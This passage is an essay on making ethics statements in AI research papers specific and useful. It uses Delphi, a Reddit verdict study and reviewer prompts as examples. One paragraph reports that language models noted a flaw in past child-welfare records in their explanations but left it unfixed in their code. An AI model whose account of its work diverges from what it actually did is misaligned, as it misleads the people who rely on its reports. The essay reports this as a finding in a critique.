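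The abstract needs only one sentence about these limits, such as "These results are a reason not to let the tested models settle disputes, but they do not show that any other use is safe." This gives the main point to people who read only the abstract.

### "Boilerplate that nobody reads"

A sceptic could accept all this advice and still think it a waste of time, because most readers of a paper look only at the abstract and perhaps the main results. Delphi's visitors had to tick three boxes before asking a question, and presumably at least some still used it for advice. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* supports part of this complaint. It criticises the NeurIPS checklist for being long and tedious, failing to reach readers and making ethics look like bureaucracy.

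Admitting a problem can also become a substitute for dealing with it. Zhang and Coston found that when they gave the newer language models no hint about the problem with past records, 86 of 150 answers on child welfare mentioned it in the explanation but didn't fix it in the code. Researchers can do much the same by warning against deployment in the ethics statement and then ranking models in a way that encourages deployment.

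The objection is strong against generic warnings, which give even an attentive reader nothing to act on, but weaker against specific ones, which can matter even if few people read them. A reviewer can ask the authors to correct a claim before publication. A hospital's lawyer checking a vendor's sales pitch may read one paper closely, and will learn more from "22.5% of verdicts changed" than from a call for caution.

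Reviewers also need a reason not to punish authors for being honest about limits, because authors who expect punishment will keep their warnings vague. The reviewer prompt in *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that review papers, includes the instruction that authors should generally be "rewarded rather than punished" for being open about limitations and possible harms.

Writing a specific statement can help even if nobody reads it. To state exactly what the Reddit study supports, someone would have to find out which model sorted the replies, which flip rate was right and who could have the data. These corrections to the research itself are easier to make early, which is a good reason to start the statement before the final week. The review of music papers suggests requiring authors to submit the statement with the abstract, a week before the conference, and showing them good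 examples from earlier years.

An ethics statement isn't binding, so a company that wants to sell automatic verdicts can ignore it. A law, a contract or a decision to withhold the model would do more to stop that company. A statement also can't replace an experiment that nobody ran, and it goes out of date quickly. A vendor can reply that the Reddit study tested models from 2024 and 2025 and that the vendor's new model is better. The vendor may be right, so researchers should state which test results would show that a new model is better, as well as what the old ones got wrong.

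The studies of ethics statements and limitations sections described here looked at what authors write, but not at what readers do afterwards. Researchers could test the effect on readers fairly easily by giving hospital managers the same paper with no ethics statement, a vague one or a specific one, and asking which jobs they would let the model do. If the specific statement made no difference, the sceptics would have a much better case, and authors would do better to put their effort into the abstract.
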